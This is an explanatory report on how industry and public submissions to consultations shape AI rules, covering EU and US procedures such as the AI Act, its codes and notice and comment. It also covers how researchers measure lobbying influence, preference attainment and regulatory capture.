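# How industry and public input shape AI rules in consultation processes

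## How consultations feed into AI rules

A consultation is a formal invitation by a public body to comment on a rule it plans or has drafted. The body publishes a set of questions or a draft text, sets a deadline, and collects written answers, known as submissions or comments, from companies, trade associations, campaign groups, academics, public authorities and private citizens. Officials who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) particularly need outside knowledge, because the firms they regulate often understand the technology better than they do. Comments also leave a public record. Outsiders usually learn only the date and the names when a lobbyist meets an official, but they can read a comment in full and compare it with the resulting rule.

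The European Union (EU) and the United States both routinely hold consultations, but they differ in their procedures and in what commenters can do if the regulator ignores their comments.

### From idea to proposal in the EU

For most EU laws, the European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend it and must agree on a single text. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to consult interested parties broadly but doesn't specify how. The Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) provide the details, covering a rule from first idea to later review. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, some months before this edition appeared, so the Act's early consultations ran under the previous edition.

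The guidelines are internal instructions to staff. According to their introduction, no "requirement" in them is a legal commitment to outsiders. Officials can also ask for an exemption because of an emergency, a legal deadline, a need for confidentiality or a political imperative to move fast.

Work on a new law starts in one of the European Commission's departments, the Directorates-General. Once the political leadership has approved the idea, the department publishes a *call for evidence* on the Have Your Say web portal. This three- or four-page document, available in all the EU's official languages, sets out the problem, the case for acting at EU level and officials' initial options. Anyone may comment. If the initiative needs a full study of its effects, a *public consultation* normally opens at the same time and runs for at least 12 weeks. Without a public consultation, the call for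 evidence stays open for four weeks. The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) announces changes that may shorten the 12-week period by up to six weeks.

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), the manual that accompanies its guidelines, says that a public consultation questionnaire should be no longer than ten pages, with general questions for citizens and, where relevant, harder ones for specialists. Respondents can also send position papers, which let them address issues they think the Commission's questions frame badly. The Commission calls unprompted remarks on a document "feedback" and reserves "consultation" for the structured exercise, but both are consultations in the ordinary sense.

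Officials may run a *targeted consultation*, in which they choose the participants, alongside the open round or instead of it. It can consist of interviews, hearings, meetings or a survey. The guidelines recommend it for very technical initiatives of little interest to the general public, which would describe much AI regulation. In the same document, the European Commission acknowledges that both forms have a weakness. People who answer an open questionnaire select themselves, so their answers do not represent the public, and organised campaigns can inflate the numbers on one side. A targeted round avoids that but can give a few groups privileged access.

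Targeted rounds also have no minimum length. BusinessEurope (2022), the main confederation of European employers, complained to the Commission about one that ran over the Christmas holidays, from 21 December 2021 to 14 January 2022, on a change to the EU's standardisation law. In the same letter, it objected that the public consultation on the Cyber Resilience Act had lasted only ten weeks. A small charity is unlikely to find such timetables easier to meet than a large confederation does.

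After the deadline, the department publishes the contributions and, within about eight weeks, a short factual summary. When all the consultation work is finished, it writes a *synopsis report*, which should explain how far the comments affected the initiative and why officials did not adopt certain suggestions. Officials do not have to reply to individual contributors, so a company that proposed a particular wording may learn how its general argument was received but has to compare texts to see whether its wording was used.

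The comments then feed into the *impact assessment*, the study of a proposal's likely effects. The department defines the problem, sets objectives, compares several options by their economic, social and environmental consequences, and where appropriate names a preferred one. Stakeholders' opinions count as evidence, alongside statistics and scientific advice. A well-documented comment is probably most useful to officials at this stage, because they need cost estimates that often only the affected firms can supply. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent body within the Commission, checks the study. If its opinion is negative, the department must submit an amended version. Other departments then review the draft law, and the commissioners adopt it as a formal proposal.

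### Negotiation between Parliament and Council

Another comment period begins when the Commission adopts a proposal. Anyone can comment on the proposal and its impact assessment for eight weeks, counted from the publication of the last language version. The head of the department summarises the comments in a letter to Parliament and the Council, but the Commission does not revise the proposal in response. Under the toolbox, the letter must not assess the comments or give the Commission's own view.

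From this point on, the Commission's consultation rules have little effect, because they bind only its own staff. Lobbying continues through meetings, position papers and suggested amendments, but without a common questionnaire or deadline. Parliament and the Council have promised to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they think it appropriate and necessary. According to the European Commission, which has an interest in making this claim, Parliament used to do this sometimes but has stopped, and the Council has never done it. A clause that first appears during the negotiation can therefore become law without any public consultation on it.

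### What remains open after a law passes

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with many details still to be settled. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many other systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of such models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of general-purpose models *with systemic risk*, the category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act largely leaves open which tests count as an evaluation, how often to repeat them and how much risk is too much. Parliament and the Council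 took three years to agree on the law, and a testing method written into it at the start would probably have been obsolete by the end. The legislators therefore left the methods to texts that officials can change faster. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from March 2025, describes the code as the place to "detail out" the Act's rules and to bring in state-of-the-art practices.

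The AI Act's copyright duty shows how detailed the questions in consultations can be. EU law lets authors and publishers reserve their rights against text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, and the Act requires a model's provider to identify and comply with such reservations. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, commits its signatories to respect robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website web-crawling programs should leave alone, and other appropriate machine-readable signals, but it leaves open which other signals are appropriate. To address this, the Commission opened a further consultation in December 2025 to draw up a list of generally agreed solutions, which it would review at least every two years, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The Commission also planned workshops, to which it would invite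 the code's signatories by default, while everyone else had to express an interest.

The Commission sets some of the detail through two main kinds of binding legal act. A *delegated act* supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. An *implementing act* sets uniform conditions for carrying the law out, such as common procedures. Neither goes through full negotiation in Parliament and the Council, although both institutions can object to a delegated act and a committee of member states votes on most implementing acts.

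Drafts of both kinds go online for four weeks. Logeart (2024), in *Does Access Mean Success*, dates this arrangement to 2015 and its mandatory form to November 2021. It works as follows:

1. The responsible department circulates the draft inside the Commission and obtains approval from its own hierarchy.
2. It publishes the draft on Have Your Say. It can do so only once per act, and cannot undo it.
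3. For four weeks anyone can comment, in any of the 24 official languages, in up to 4,000 characters plus one attachment. The comments appear on the portal.
4. The department assesses the comments and changes the draft or leaves it alone. For a delegated act it explains its choices in the memorandum that accompanies the text; for an implementing act it does so in the committee meeting, and the explanation goes into the published record.
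5. The Commission adopts the final text.

Comments at this stage concern the draft's wording, and changing a few words can decide whether a product complies. The European Commission does not accept earlier talks with selected stakeholders as a substitute for the four-week comment period, or exempt drafts for being too technical for most people. It tells its departments to read the exceptions narrowly. These cover urgent measures, acts that leave the Commission no real choice, decisions on individual products, and drafts on which an EU agency has already consulted in full. An exception for business secrets and security threats seems the most likely to matter for rules on advanced AI.

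One AI example is the draft implementing act on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test AI systems before selling them. It was open for comment from 2 December 2025 to 6 January 2026, which was slightly longer than the minimum but again included Christmas.

Codes of practice and guidelines on how to read a law fall outside this scheme because the 2021 list of texts on which the Commission must take comments includes neither. The Commission can therefore design a process for each one. For the general-purpose AI code, it appointed independent experts as chairs, who drafted the text over several rounds with nearly 1,000 participants. For the template that providers use to summarise their training data, it used more than 430 responses to a broader consultation, then asked the code's participants for further comments. Signing the code is voluntary, but its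 content still matters a good deal because the Commission intended it as a central means for providers to show that they comply with the Act, and a company that declines to sign has to find another way.

### Notice and comment in the United States

American federal agencies write rules under statutes that Congress often words broadly. The Administrative Procedure Act prescribes the usual method, called *notice and comment*. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three steps: the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments in writing or at hearings, and must then consider those comments before it issues the final rule. Most agencies post the proposals and comments on a public website, regulations.gov.

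This formally resembles the EU's four weeks, but Logeart points out that American agencies are legally obliged to respond to the comments they receive, and an agency that fails to address one risks a lawsuit. A company or campaign group can therefore use its comment twice, first to persuade the agency and later to argue in court that the agency overlooked something. The Commission has no comparable obligation and runs no comparable risk. It promises to explain itself in synopsis reports and memoranda, but the guidelines containing that promise state that they have no legal force.

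The threat of a lawsuit gives American agencies a reason to answer comments, but they can answer at length without changing anything, so they don't necessarily give way more often. Tran and colleagues cite Love, who argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. European officials don't have this motive, so when they adopt a suggestion, the change is somewhat better evidence of what they found persuasive.

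Much of the public comment on AI in the United States also takes place outside this procedure. The 40 federal files that Tran and colleagues collected include requests for information, in which an agency asks questions without proposing a rule or committing to make one. The results include guidance documents, white papers and reports.

Europeans who think the Commission has broken its own consultation rules can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed three such cases in June 2026, including one about the preparation of a proposal on corporate sustainability. The Ombudsman can make recommendations but cannot annul a law. The recommendations still had some effect, since the Commission cited them in April 2026 when it set out minimum requirements for urgent proposals.

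### Who takes part

Commenters on the EU portal choose their own label from a list that includes company, business association, non-governmental organisation, consumer organisation, environmental organisation, trade union, academic institution, public authority and citizen. Tran and colleagues labelled the American files themselves, using six categories: individual, civil society organisation, trade or coalition organisation, business, university and government. Researchers often merge companies and their associations into "business", which is convenient but hides differences such as those between a large developer of AI models and an association of small firms that buy access to them.

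Who appears to dominate consultations depends on whether one counts all comments or only those from organisations. Logeart gathered 129,153 comments on 482 draft EU regulations between 2015 and 2023. Citizens wrote 119,593 of them, about 93 per cent. Among the rest, companies and business associations sent 5,415 and non-governmental organisations sent 1,141. Businesses can also outnumber citizens on a subject that few citizens follow. The Commission's recent call for evidence on reforming its own law-making received 288 submissions, including 122 from companies and business associations and only 31 from citizens.

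The American data show a similar pattern. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments on AI and set aside 10,452 as too short to be likely to contain much substance, including 8,327 from individuals. After further sifting, they compared the evidence that each type of participant offered in the remaining 2,664 comments. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than the other participants, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and more legal sources. This difference does not measure the quality of what businesses know, because a company can describe its own systems without citing anybody.

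## What it means for a submission to influence a rule

Suppose a regulator publishes a draft that gives developers of the most capable AI models five days to report a serious incident. A developer objects that five days is too short and asks for fifteen. The final rule allows fifteen. The developer may have influenced the rule, but officials might have settled on fifteen days without its letter.

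A submission's influence on a rule is the difference between the rule the regulator adopted and the one it would have adopted if the submission had never arrived and everything up to that point had been the same. Suppose a draft rule sets a five-day deadline, a developer sends a letter asking for more time, and the adopted rule allows fifteen days. The letter gained the developer ten days if officials would otherwise have kept the deadline at five, but only three if they would have moved it to twelve anyway.

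Political scientists have long defined power in a similar way. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) quotes Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) instead defines influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what is decided. Under this definition, a clumsy letter that provoked officials into setting a stricter deadline, against its sender's wishes, would have had an effect but no influence, though it seems simpler to say that it had influence in the wrong direction.

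The definition also covers rules that stay the same. Suppose a campaign group had asked for a one-day deadline, and officials kept the draft's five days because the developer objected. The developer's letter would then have made a difference of four days. Dür calls this counteractive lobbying, and it means that influence cannot be measured just by comparing a draft with the final text.

Influence is hard to establish because researchers can read the adopted rule but have to infer what it would have been without the submission.

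### What is easier to count

Influence is hard to observe, so people often measure participation instead, because it is the easiest thing to count. Logeart's figures on who comments on draft EU rules would be the same even if officials had ignored every comment. Access, meaning direct contact with the officials who write the rule, is a better sign of influence, but a developer can meet with officials many times without persuading them. Halpin and Fraussen (2017) observe that scholars often use such proxies for a group's importance, and agree with those who think influence itself is best assessed one issue at a time.

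Success means getting the rule one wanted, for whatever reason. Oeri and colleagues point out that an actor can get what it wants without having contributed anything, so some researchers use the term "lobbying success" when they have measured only whether the outcome matches an actor's preferences.

A regulator is responsive when it changes a rule in the direction commenters asked for. It can be responsive without any single submission being influential. If forty companies ask to extend a five-day deadline to fifteen days, and officials would have agreed after hearing from ten of them, the rule would be the same without any one of the forty letters. But if none had been sent, the deadline might well have stayed at five days.

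### Five hard cases

A submission can match the final rule without having influenced it, because the regulator may have already decided. If its own lawyers had warned that a five-day deadline clashed with another law, and officials had already settled on fifteen days when they opened the comments, the developer's letter had no influence. Influence is harder to judge if officials chose fifteen days because they expected the developer to make trouble over anything shorter. In that case the developer influenced the rule, though its letter did not. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably allows for the farm lobbies' reaction before it proposes any reform. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* covers research on how business lobbying can intimidate American agencies in a similar way.

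A minister might also demand the same change in the same week as the letter. If the demand was enough on its own, the rule would have changed without the letter. But the letter may also have been enough on its own, in which case the rule would have changed without the demand too, and the definition seems to imply that neither influenced it. The sensible response is to consider what would have happened without both and credit the change to the two together, as there may be no further fact about which one was responsible.

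The minister's reason for making the demand also matters. If a developer had persuaded the minister, it would have changed the rule by lobbying, even if officials never read its submission. In the United States, interest groups also lobby the president's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015) used more than 1,500 regulations to test whether such lobbying leads to changes.

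A third complication is bluffing. The developer wants ten days, asks for fifteen because it expects officials to cut the figure, and gets ten. It has everything it wanted but only two-thirds of what it asked for. The counterfactual definition handles this fairly well, because it compares the ten days with the deadline the rule would have set without the letter. The developer's private wishes matter only for judging how satisfied it should be. An honest request for ten days might have produced a deadline of seven, but that comparison shows whether bluffing helped, which is a separate question from whether sending a letter made a difference.

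A developer that leaves the writing to its trade association has no submission of its own that could have influenced the rule. Whether the company itself had influence depends on what it did inside the association. It may have drafted the text and paid for the lawyers, or it may have done nothing and benefited from the result. Judge-Lord argues in *Policy Influence* that researchers should study the lobbying coalition instead of the individual comment, and should attribute both a lawyer's technical comment and a thousand form letters to the wider effort they support. This avoids the double counting that would occur if every member of an association got full credit for its letter, but researchers can then no longer tell which member mattered.

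In the last case, influence keeps an issue out of the consultation. Suppose officials had planned to require outside evaluation of AI models, but developers talked them out of it in private. If the published draft doesn't mention the requirement, few people will comment on its absence.

Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied this stage for 19 rules at seven American transport agencies. "Ex parte" lobbying means private conversations with officials that leave no public record. Each rule began with an advance notice, in which the agency asks questions before drafting anything, so Yackee could identify 133 interested parties early. Yackee surveyed them by telephone, analysed the agencies' documents, and interviewed 15 officials for background. Private contacts sometimes affected what the agencies proposed, even after statistical controls for more public ways of taking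 part. Yackee also found suggestive evidence that such contacts contributed to the withdrawal of some rules.

Officials have good reason to take lobbyists' calls before publishing a proposal, because they need technical data to make it workable and want to know who will oppose it. By the time Yackee wrote, many American departments largely blocked private contacts after a proposal was published, or required a summary of them in the public file, but no similar restrictions covered the months before. Lobbyists' gains in those months tend to last, since courts are often critical of a final rule that goes beyond the scope of the proposal.

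In all these cases except the bluff, a submission's influence can differ from its sender's. A researcher could correctly show that the comments on an AI rule changed almost nothing, even though the companies that wrote them had shaped most of the rule.

### How researchers look for influence

The most common approach in the EU literature, when Dür surveyed it, was *process tracing*. The researcher uses interviews, documents and press reports to reconstruct, step by step, what an interest group wanted, whom it reached, how officials reacted, what happened to the text, and whether the group said it was pleased. Maria Green Cowles used this method to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large companies, helped bring about the Single European Act, a major EU treaty reform of the 1980s. Her evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of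 its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

Process tracing is the best available method for the cases of the regulator that had already decided and the meddling minister, because a single dated document can settle the question. If an internal draft from before the consultation already contains the fifteen-day figure, the figure did not come from the developer's letter. But the researcher has to find that draft. Dür warns that scholars who apply the method strictly may mistake missing evidence for a lack of influence, so the method tends to underestimate influence. Private lobbying before the consultation often leaves such a gap in the evidence. Anticipation is even harder to trace, because there may have been no contact to discover.

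Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim influence and officials like to deny it. In Brussels, the easiest people to interview are usually Commission officials, who may have a stake in how events are described.

Researchers can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether those facts amount to influence. Dür discusses Irina Michalowitz's case study of an oil companies' forum that fought off a planned European fund to compensate for oil pollution. Michalowitz concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because its influence was limited to technical questions. Dür replies that a group should count as highly influential if it achieves its aims. Dür's view seems better for AI rules, since the answer to a technical question, such as what counts as an evaluation, can determine most of what a developer has to do.

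A second strategy is to ask people who was influential, which researchers call measuring *attributed influence*. Researchers can ask groups about themselves or each other, or they can ask outside experts. Surveys are relatively cheap, and the answers can in principle cover every channel, including early private lobbying that no document records. But surveys only measure perceptions. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has all the influence. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

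Surveys are least reliable in the hard cases where respondents cannot know the answer. An outsider doesn't know whether officials had decided before the consultation, and will probably credit whoever campaigned most visibly. When a trade association writes on behalf of a silent member, respondents may name the association or its most famous member, whether or not that member did anything.

The third strategy is to compare what each group wanted with what the final rule says, and to treat closeness as a sign of influence. This is called measuring *preference attainment*. Its main advantage is that researchers don't need evidence of how the influence worked, so the measure includes the effects of secret lobbying. For the same reason, a developer gets full credit for a rule it wanted even if the regulator had already decided on it or a minister had made the same demand. A group that asks for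 more than it wants scores lower than it should, because researchers usually have only its stated position. Interviews may not help, since the group may keep misstating its aims afterward. A company that never stated a position can't be scored.

The Regulatory Review notes that political scientists have traditionally looked for business influence in the differences between proposed and final rules. This method works especially poorly for issues removed before the draft. A developer that got its way before publication has nothing left to ask for, so by this measure it looks like a group that changed nothing. A sample of published proposals also excludes any proposal that was blocked altogether.

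Oeri and colleagues tested how far these measures agree. They invited 680 organisations active in Swiss energy policy to take a survey and received 312 usable responses. Respondents rated their own influence on a six-point scale and listed the organisations they thought influential. To measure preference attainment, the researchers took 44 questions from the official multiple-choice consultations on two energy and climate bills and compared each organisation's answers with what parliament passed. Self-ratings and reputations showed some sign of being correlated, but attainment seemed to capture something different. Organisations with larger political budgets were rated as more influential, both by themselves and by others, but were less likely to get the outcomes they had asked for.

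This could be because rich organisations take on the hardest fights, or because people assume money buys influence when it doesn't. The survey can't show which explanation is right. It does show that a claim such as "well-funded groups have more influence" can be true or false depending on the measure, so it is worth checking how a study measured influence before quoting its result.

Finally, researchers can trace text by looking for wording that a submission shares with the final rule, often with matching algorithms. An unusual phrase that appears in a developer's letter and then in the rule, but not in the draft, is better evidence of influence than a shared opinion, because two people seldom write the same odd sentence independently. This method helps somewhat with the regulator that had already decided, but less with the minister, who may have passed on the same paragraph, or the association,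 whose text may be a member's unpublished draft. It can miss the bluffer's influence entirely, since officials who grant two-thirds of a request may write the compromise in their own words. If lobbying kept a clause out of the rule, there is no text to match.

Dür recommends combining methods. If process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, using both may correct the errors. One existing scheme combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players, and the researcher's reconstruction. The advice is sensible, but the errors cancel only if they are of similar size, and nobody knows whether they are. Dür also concedes that it is unclear what to conclude when the methods disagree, as they did in Switzerland.

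### When influence amounts to capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as occurring when regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This is stricter than the way the term is often used. People who dislike a rule often say that industry has captured the regulator, a diagnosis Carpenter and Moss think is far too common.

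Anyone who claims capture should therefore describe the public interest specifically enough that critics could show the description to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry deliberately pursued this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it, a requirement that adds intent to the counterfactual test.

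Agreeing with a developer's letter isn't enough for a rule to meet these conditions. Fifteen days may be the better deadline if reports written within five are mostly guesswork, in which case the developer and the public wanted the same thing. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the same book, lists other explanations for a correlation between decisions and industry's wishes, including ordinary representation of an affected group and a rational weighing of facts about the firms. Officials can also make mistakes that happen to benefit someone. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who argued that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed" because all regulation redistributes income.

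A motive to influence a rule does not prove influence either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to advise a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. As Carpenter and Moss say, the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted the railroads would capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

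Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. Under *weak* capture, industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. Older theories concentrated on firms that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive* capture, in which firms make rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest warrants. A large AI developer might welcome duties that smaller rivals can't afford, or press officials to weaken its own duties.

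Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are currently more common. That seems right for casual accusations. Still, evidence of intent is hardest to get from companies that lobby discreetly, so the standard is less likely to catch them than companies that put their demands in writing.

Consultation records can provide evidence for only part of a claim that a submission influenced a rule. Tran and colleagues found that businesses offered less evidence than other commenters on American AI policy, and they see little support for the idea that comments *alone* let firms gain control over regulators through the volume of technical information they submit. But they studied what commenters supplied and did not trace what agencies did with it.

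The public interest remains the most contestable part of the definition. Carpenter, writing later in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes the legislature has passed and asking whether industry has pulled policy away from them. This would work for some parts of the AI Act. For example, a later text that excused providers from assessing systemic risks would plainly depart from the Act. But on questions the Act leaves open, such as how much risk is too much, officials could concede a lot to companies without contradicting the law.

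## Preference attainment as a measure of lobbying success

Preference attainment measures lobbying success by comparing what a group wanted with what the final rule contains. This is cruder than reconstructing a decision from documents and interviews, but a researcher can do it for thousands of groups at once. Political scientists have used the method to study which kinds of group do best in EU law-making. Some conclude that business does worse than citizen groups, some that it does better, and some that the type of group makes no difference. Their results differ this much partly because the score depends on the starting point from which they measure success.

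### How the score works

The obvious measure is the distance between the rule a group asked for and the rule it got. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, use a made-up case to show why it misleads. On a scale from 0 to 100, one group wants 20, another wants 50, and the outcome is 35. Both end up 15 points from their goal, so they seem to have done equally well. But if the law would have stood at 20 without a new decision, the first group had everything it wanted and lost part of it, while the second escaped something worse. Their score therefore compares two distances:

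attainment = |reference point − ideal position| − |final rule − ideal position|

The ideal position is the rule the group would choose if it could. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, not its direction. A positive score means the outcome is closer to the group's ideal position than the reference point was, and a negative score means it is further away.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 (no rule) to 100 (a very strict one), and existing law stands at 0. The Commission proposes 80, and Parliament and the Council settle on 60. Business wants 20, and citizen groups want 100. Citizen groups are organisations, such as environmental or consumer groups, whose cause has no direct link to their members' jobs.

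| Reference point | Business (wants 20) | Citizen groups (want 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law (0) | 20 − 40 = −20 | 100 − 40 = +60 |
| Commission's proposal (80) | 60 − 40 = +20 | 20 − 40 = −20 |

Both sides finish 40 points from what they wanted, so measuring only that distance gives a draw. Two other calculations are equally correct but give different results. Business lost relative to existing law, a baseline that shows whether a group is better off than it was before. It won relative to the Commission's proposal, a baseline that shows whether a group gained ground after the plans were published. A company complaining about red tape would naturally measure from existing law, while a campaign group complaining about that company's lobbyists would measure from the proposal.

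Neither existing law nor the proposal is quite the right reference point for measuring influence, which is defined relative to the rule officials would have made without the lobbying. Existing law is a good substitute for that rule if no law would have passed, and the proposal is a good substitute if it would have passed unchanged, but usually neither is true.

The reference point also limits how much each side can win or lose. If we measure from existing law in the example, citizen groups can't lose, because their worst outcome, no rule at all, scores 0. Business can gain at most 20 points, if the final rule is exactly 20, and it scores below 0 if the rule is above 40. A company that wanted no rule can't score above 0. Part of the gap between the two sides' scores therefore comes from the reference point rather than from lobbying.

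Bluffing can distort the score as much as a badly chosen reference point. A reader who had worked in lobbying commented on Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall's blog summary of their study that business treats lobbying as a negotiation and asks for more than it expects to get. If business in the example says 20 but would be content with 40, its true score measured from existing law is 40 − 20 = +20, not −20. The reader added that a business lobbyist has no interest in advertising a success and prefers regulators to feel that they have won.

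### Asking officials where everyone stood

Lobbyists don't state their ideal positions as numbers between 0 and 100, so researchers have to construct those numbers. Dür and colleagues did so by interviewing the Commission officials who had been responsible for the legislative proposals they studied. They drew a random sample of proposals from 2008 to 2010 and, with six exceptions, kept only those that at least two of five newspapers and news services had mentioned. They completed interviews on 70 of the 125 proposals they started with.

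The 95 interviews lasted 70 minutes on average. Each official named up to three issues on which stakeholders had disagreed. For each issue, the official placed the two most opposed lobbyists at 0 and 100 on a scale, then placed the other groups, the Commission, the Council and Parliament relative to them. The official also placed the final outcome and, last, the *reversion point*, which is where policy would have ended up if the institutions had failed to agree. The reversion point is nearly always existing law, but it can differ if, for instance, a law is about to expire. Dür and colleagues used it as their reference point.

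One of their issues was how much noise car tyres may make. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tightening of the existing limits, which put them at 0, the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for every type of tyre, which put them at 100. The final law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels, depending on the tyre's width, and the official judged this to be three-quarters of the way to the environmental groups' position. The environmental groups therefore score 100 − 25 = +75, and the manufacturers score 0 − 75 = −75.

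A scale built this way has no fixed unit. A 75-point difference may amount to a few decibels on tyre noise, but on another issue it may decide whether a whole industry needs a licence. Dür and colleagues treat the distances as comparable because each is relative to what the lobbyists were fighting over. To rely less on exact distances, they also sorted the scores into wins (more than five points gained), losses (more than five points lost) and draws.

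Two coders also checked the officials' memories against the groups' own consultation submissions, which were available for 251 of the positions. The coders placed each group at the left, middle or right of the issue, and their placements agreed closely with the officials' (0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the officials' account of what the groups had asked for. But the score depends just as much on the locations of the outcome and the reversion point, which still rest on the officials' judgement.

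Dür and colleagues found 112 issues and 1,043 positions, of which 651 belonged to business. About 65 per cent of citizen groups won and 12 per cent lost, while 39 per cent of business actors won and 44 per cent lost. Citizen groups gained 25 points on average, and business lost about 2. Business still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups after adjustment for factors such as media attention, the groups' technical knowledge and their distance from the Commission's position. The gap appeared for both individual firms and associations, and whether or not business was divided.

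Some citizen groups might be fronts for companies. When a reader raised this, David Marshall replied that the team had checked every group and reclassified a few whose members were wholly or largely big businesses, all in the extractive industries. In two cases, the policymakers had not known who the members were.

Dür and colleagues attribute their result to what the Commission chooses to propose. The Commission wants a steady flow of legislation, and since most of the single market already exists, new laws mainly regulate how firms operate within it. Business tends to prefer the lighter rules already in force. The Commission also avoids proposals that it expects to fail. Of the proposals it introduced in 2008, 108 had completed the process when Dür and colleagues were writing, and only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn. On this account, business lobbies heavily in Brussels to limit its losses.

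Business did better on issues with little conflict among interest groups, gaining almost 10 points on average, compared with a loss of almost 9 points on issues with a lot of conflict. On the 39 issues that no citizen group lobbied on, it gained about 8 points. There was no clear difference between business and citizen groups on laws where Parliament had only a limited say. If the same holds for AI, business should find the technical acts that fill in the details of the AI Act easier to shape than the Act itself, although Dür and colleagues studied only legislation.

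### Estimating positions from word counts

Interviews are slow and rely on people who took part in the events. Consultations leave thousands of written submissions, which researchers can code by hand, reading each one and recording its position. They can also use the tick-box answers in a consultation questionnaire. Wüest's *How Does Policymaking in the European Union Respond to Stakeholder Preferences?* uses these answers for 43 proposals, recording how much each type of stakeholder supported each option and whether the Commission then included it.

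A third way is to have a computer program estimate positions from the words people use. *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (Klüver, 2009) proposed this for interest groups. Part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't depend on anyone's recollection. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a student thesis on the consultation that preceded the AI Act, used computer-assisted analysis to avoid interviewing the political actors it studied.

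Klüver used Wordfish, a program that political scientists had mostly applied to party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. It relies on the idea that people who want different things use different words, or at least use the same words at different rates. The older program Wordscores needs reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows. Wordfish works without such texts, so it suits lobbying research, which has none.

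Klüver's conference paper *Interest group influence on EU policy-making* (2009) describes the procedure. Klüver found that 162 of the 991 directives and regulations the Commission proposed between 2000 and 2008 had followed an online consultation. Klüver excluded 41 that had offered only fixed answers, 51 with unpublished submissions, and 6 with no earlier Commission paper to serve as a starting point. A few more exclusions left 60. Klüver then dropped REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, because its roughly 6,000 submissions would have taken more work than the other 59 consultations together. The paper gives results for the first 15.

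The analysis of each consultation went like this:

1. Klüver removed everything in a submission that was not about the issue, such as contact details. Some groups had copied out the Commission's questions before answering them. Klüver deleted these copies, because they would have made the groups look closer to the Commission than they were.
2. Software stripped out numbers and very common words and cut the remaining words to their stems, so that "regulate" and "regulation" counted as the same word. Klüver then dropped every stem that appeared in 15 per cent or fewer of the texts on that issue.
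3. The software counted how often each remaining stem appeared in each text.
4. Wordfish used these counts to estimate a position for every text, including the Commission's own.
5. Klüver compared the Commission's position before and after the consultation and checked which groups it had moved towards.

The fourth step uses this equation:

expected count of word j in text i = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼ × ωᵢ)

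α accounts for the length of the text, and ψ for how common the word is overall. The weight β measures how strongly a word separates one side from the other, and ω is the position of the text, which the researcher wants to estimate. The model assumes that actual counts vary around the expected ones according to a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts of events.

Suppose the stem "burden" has a weight of 0.7, and a company at +1 and a charity at −1 send letters of equal length. The model predicts that the company will use the word about four times as often as the charity, since exp(0.7 × 2) is roughly 4. A word that both sides use at the same rate has a weight near zero and does not help estimate position. The program estimates both the weights and the positions from the word counts. It starts with provisional values and adjusts them until they fit the counts as well as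 possible.

Wordfish sets the average position on each issue to 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 1. A distance of one unit on tyre noise therefore can't be compared with one unit on another law. Instead of comparing raw distances, Klüver used three measures: whether the Commission moved in the group's direction, whether it ended up closer to the group than it began, and by what proportion the distance changed. The first two can differ. If a group stands at 0.5 and the Commission goes from 1 to −1, the Commission has moved in the group's direction but finished further away. The three measures gave similar results, with correlations of at least 0.82.

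Klüver took the Commission's first position from its consultation paper and its second from the preamble of its formal proposal. The reference point is therefore the Commission's early thinking, and the "final rule" is a proposal that Parliament and the Council had yet to amend.

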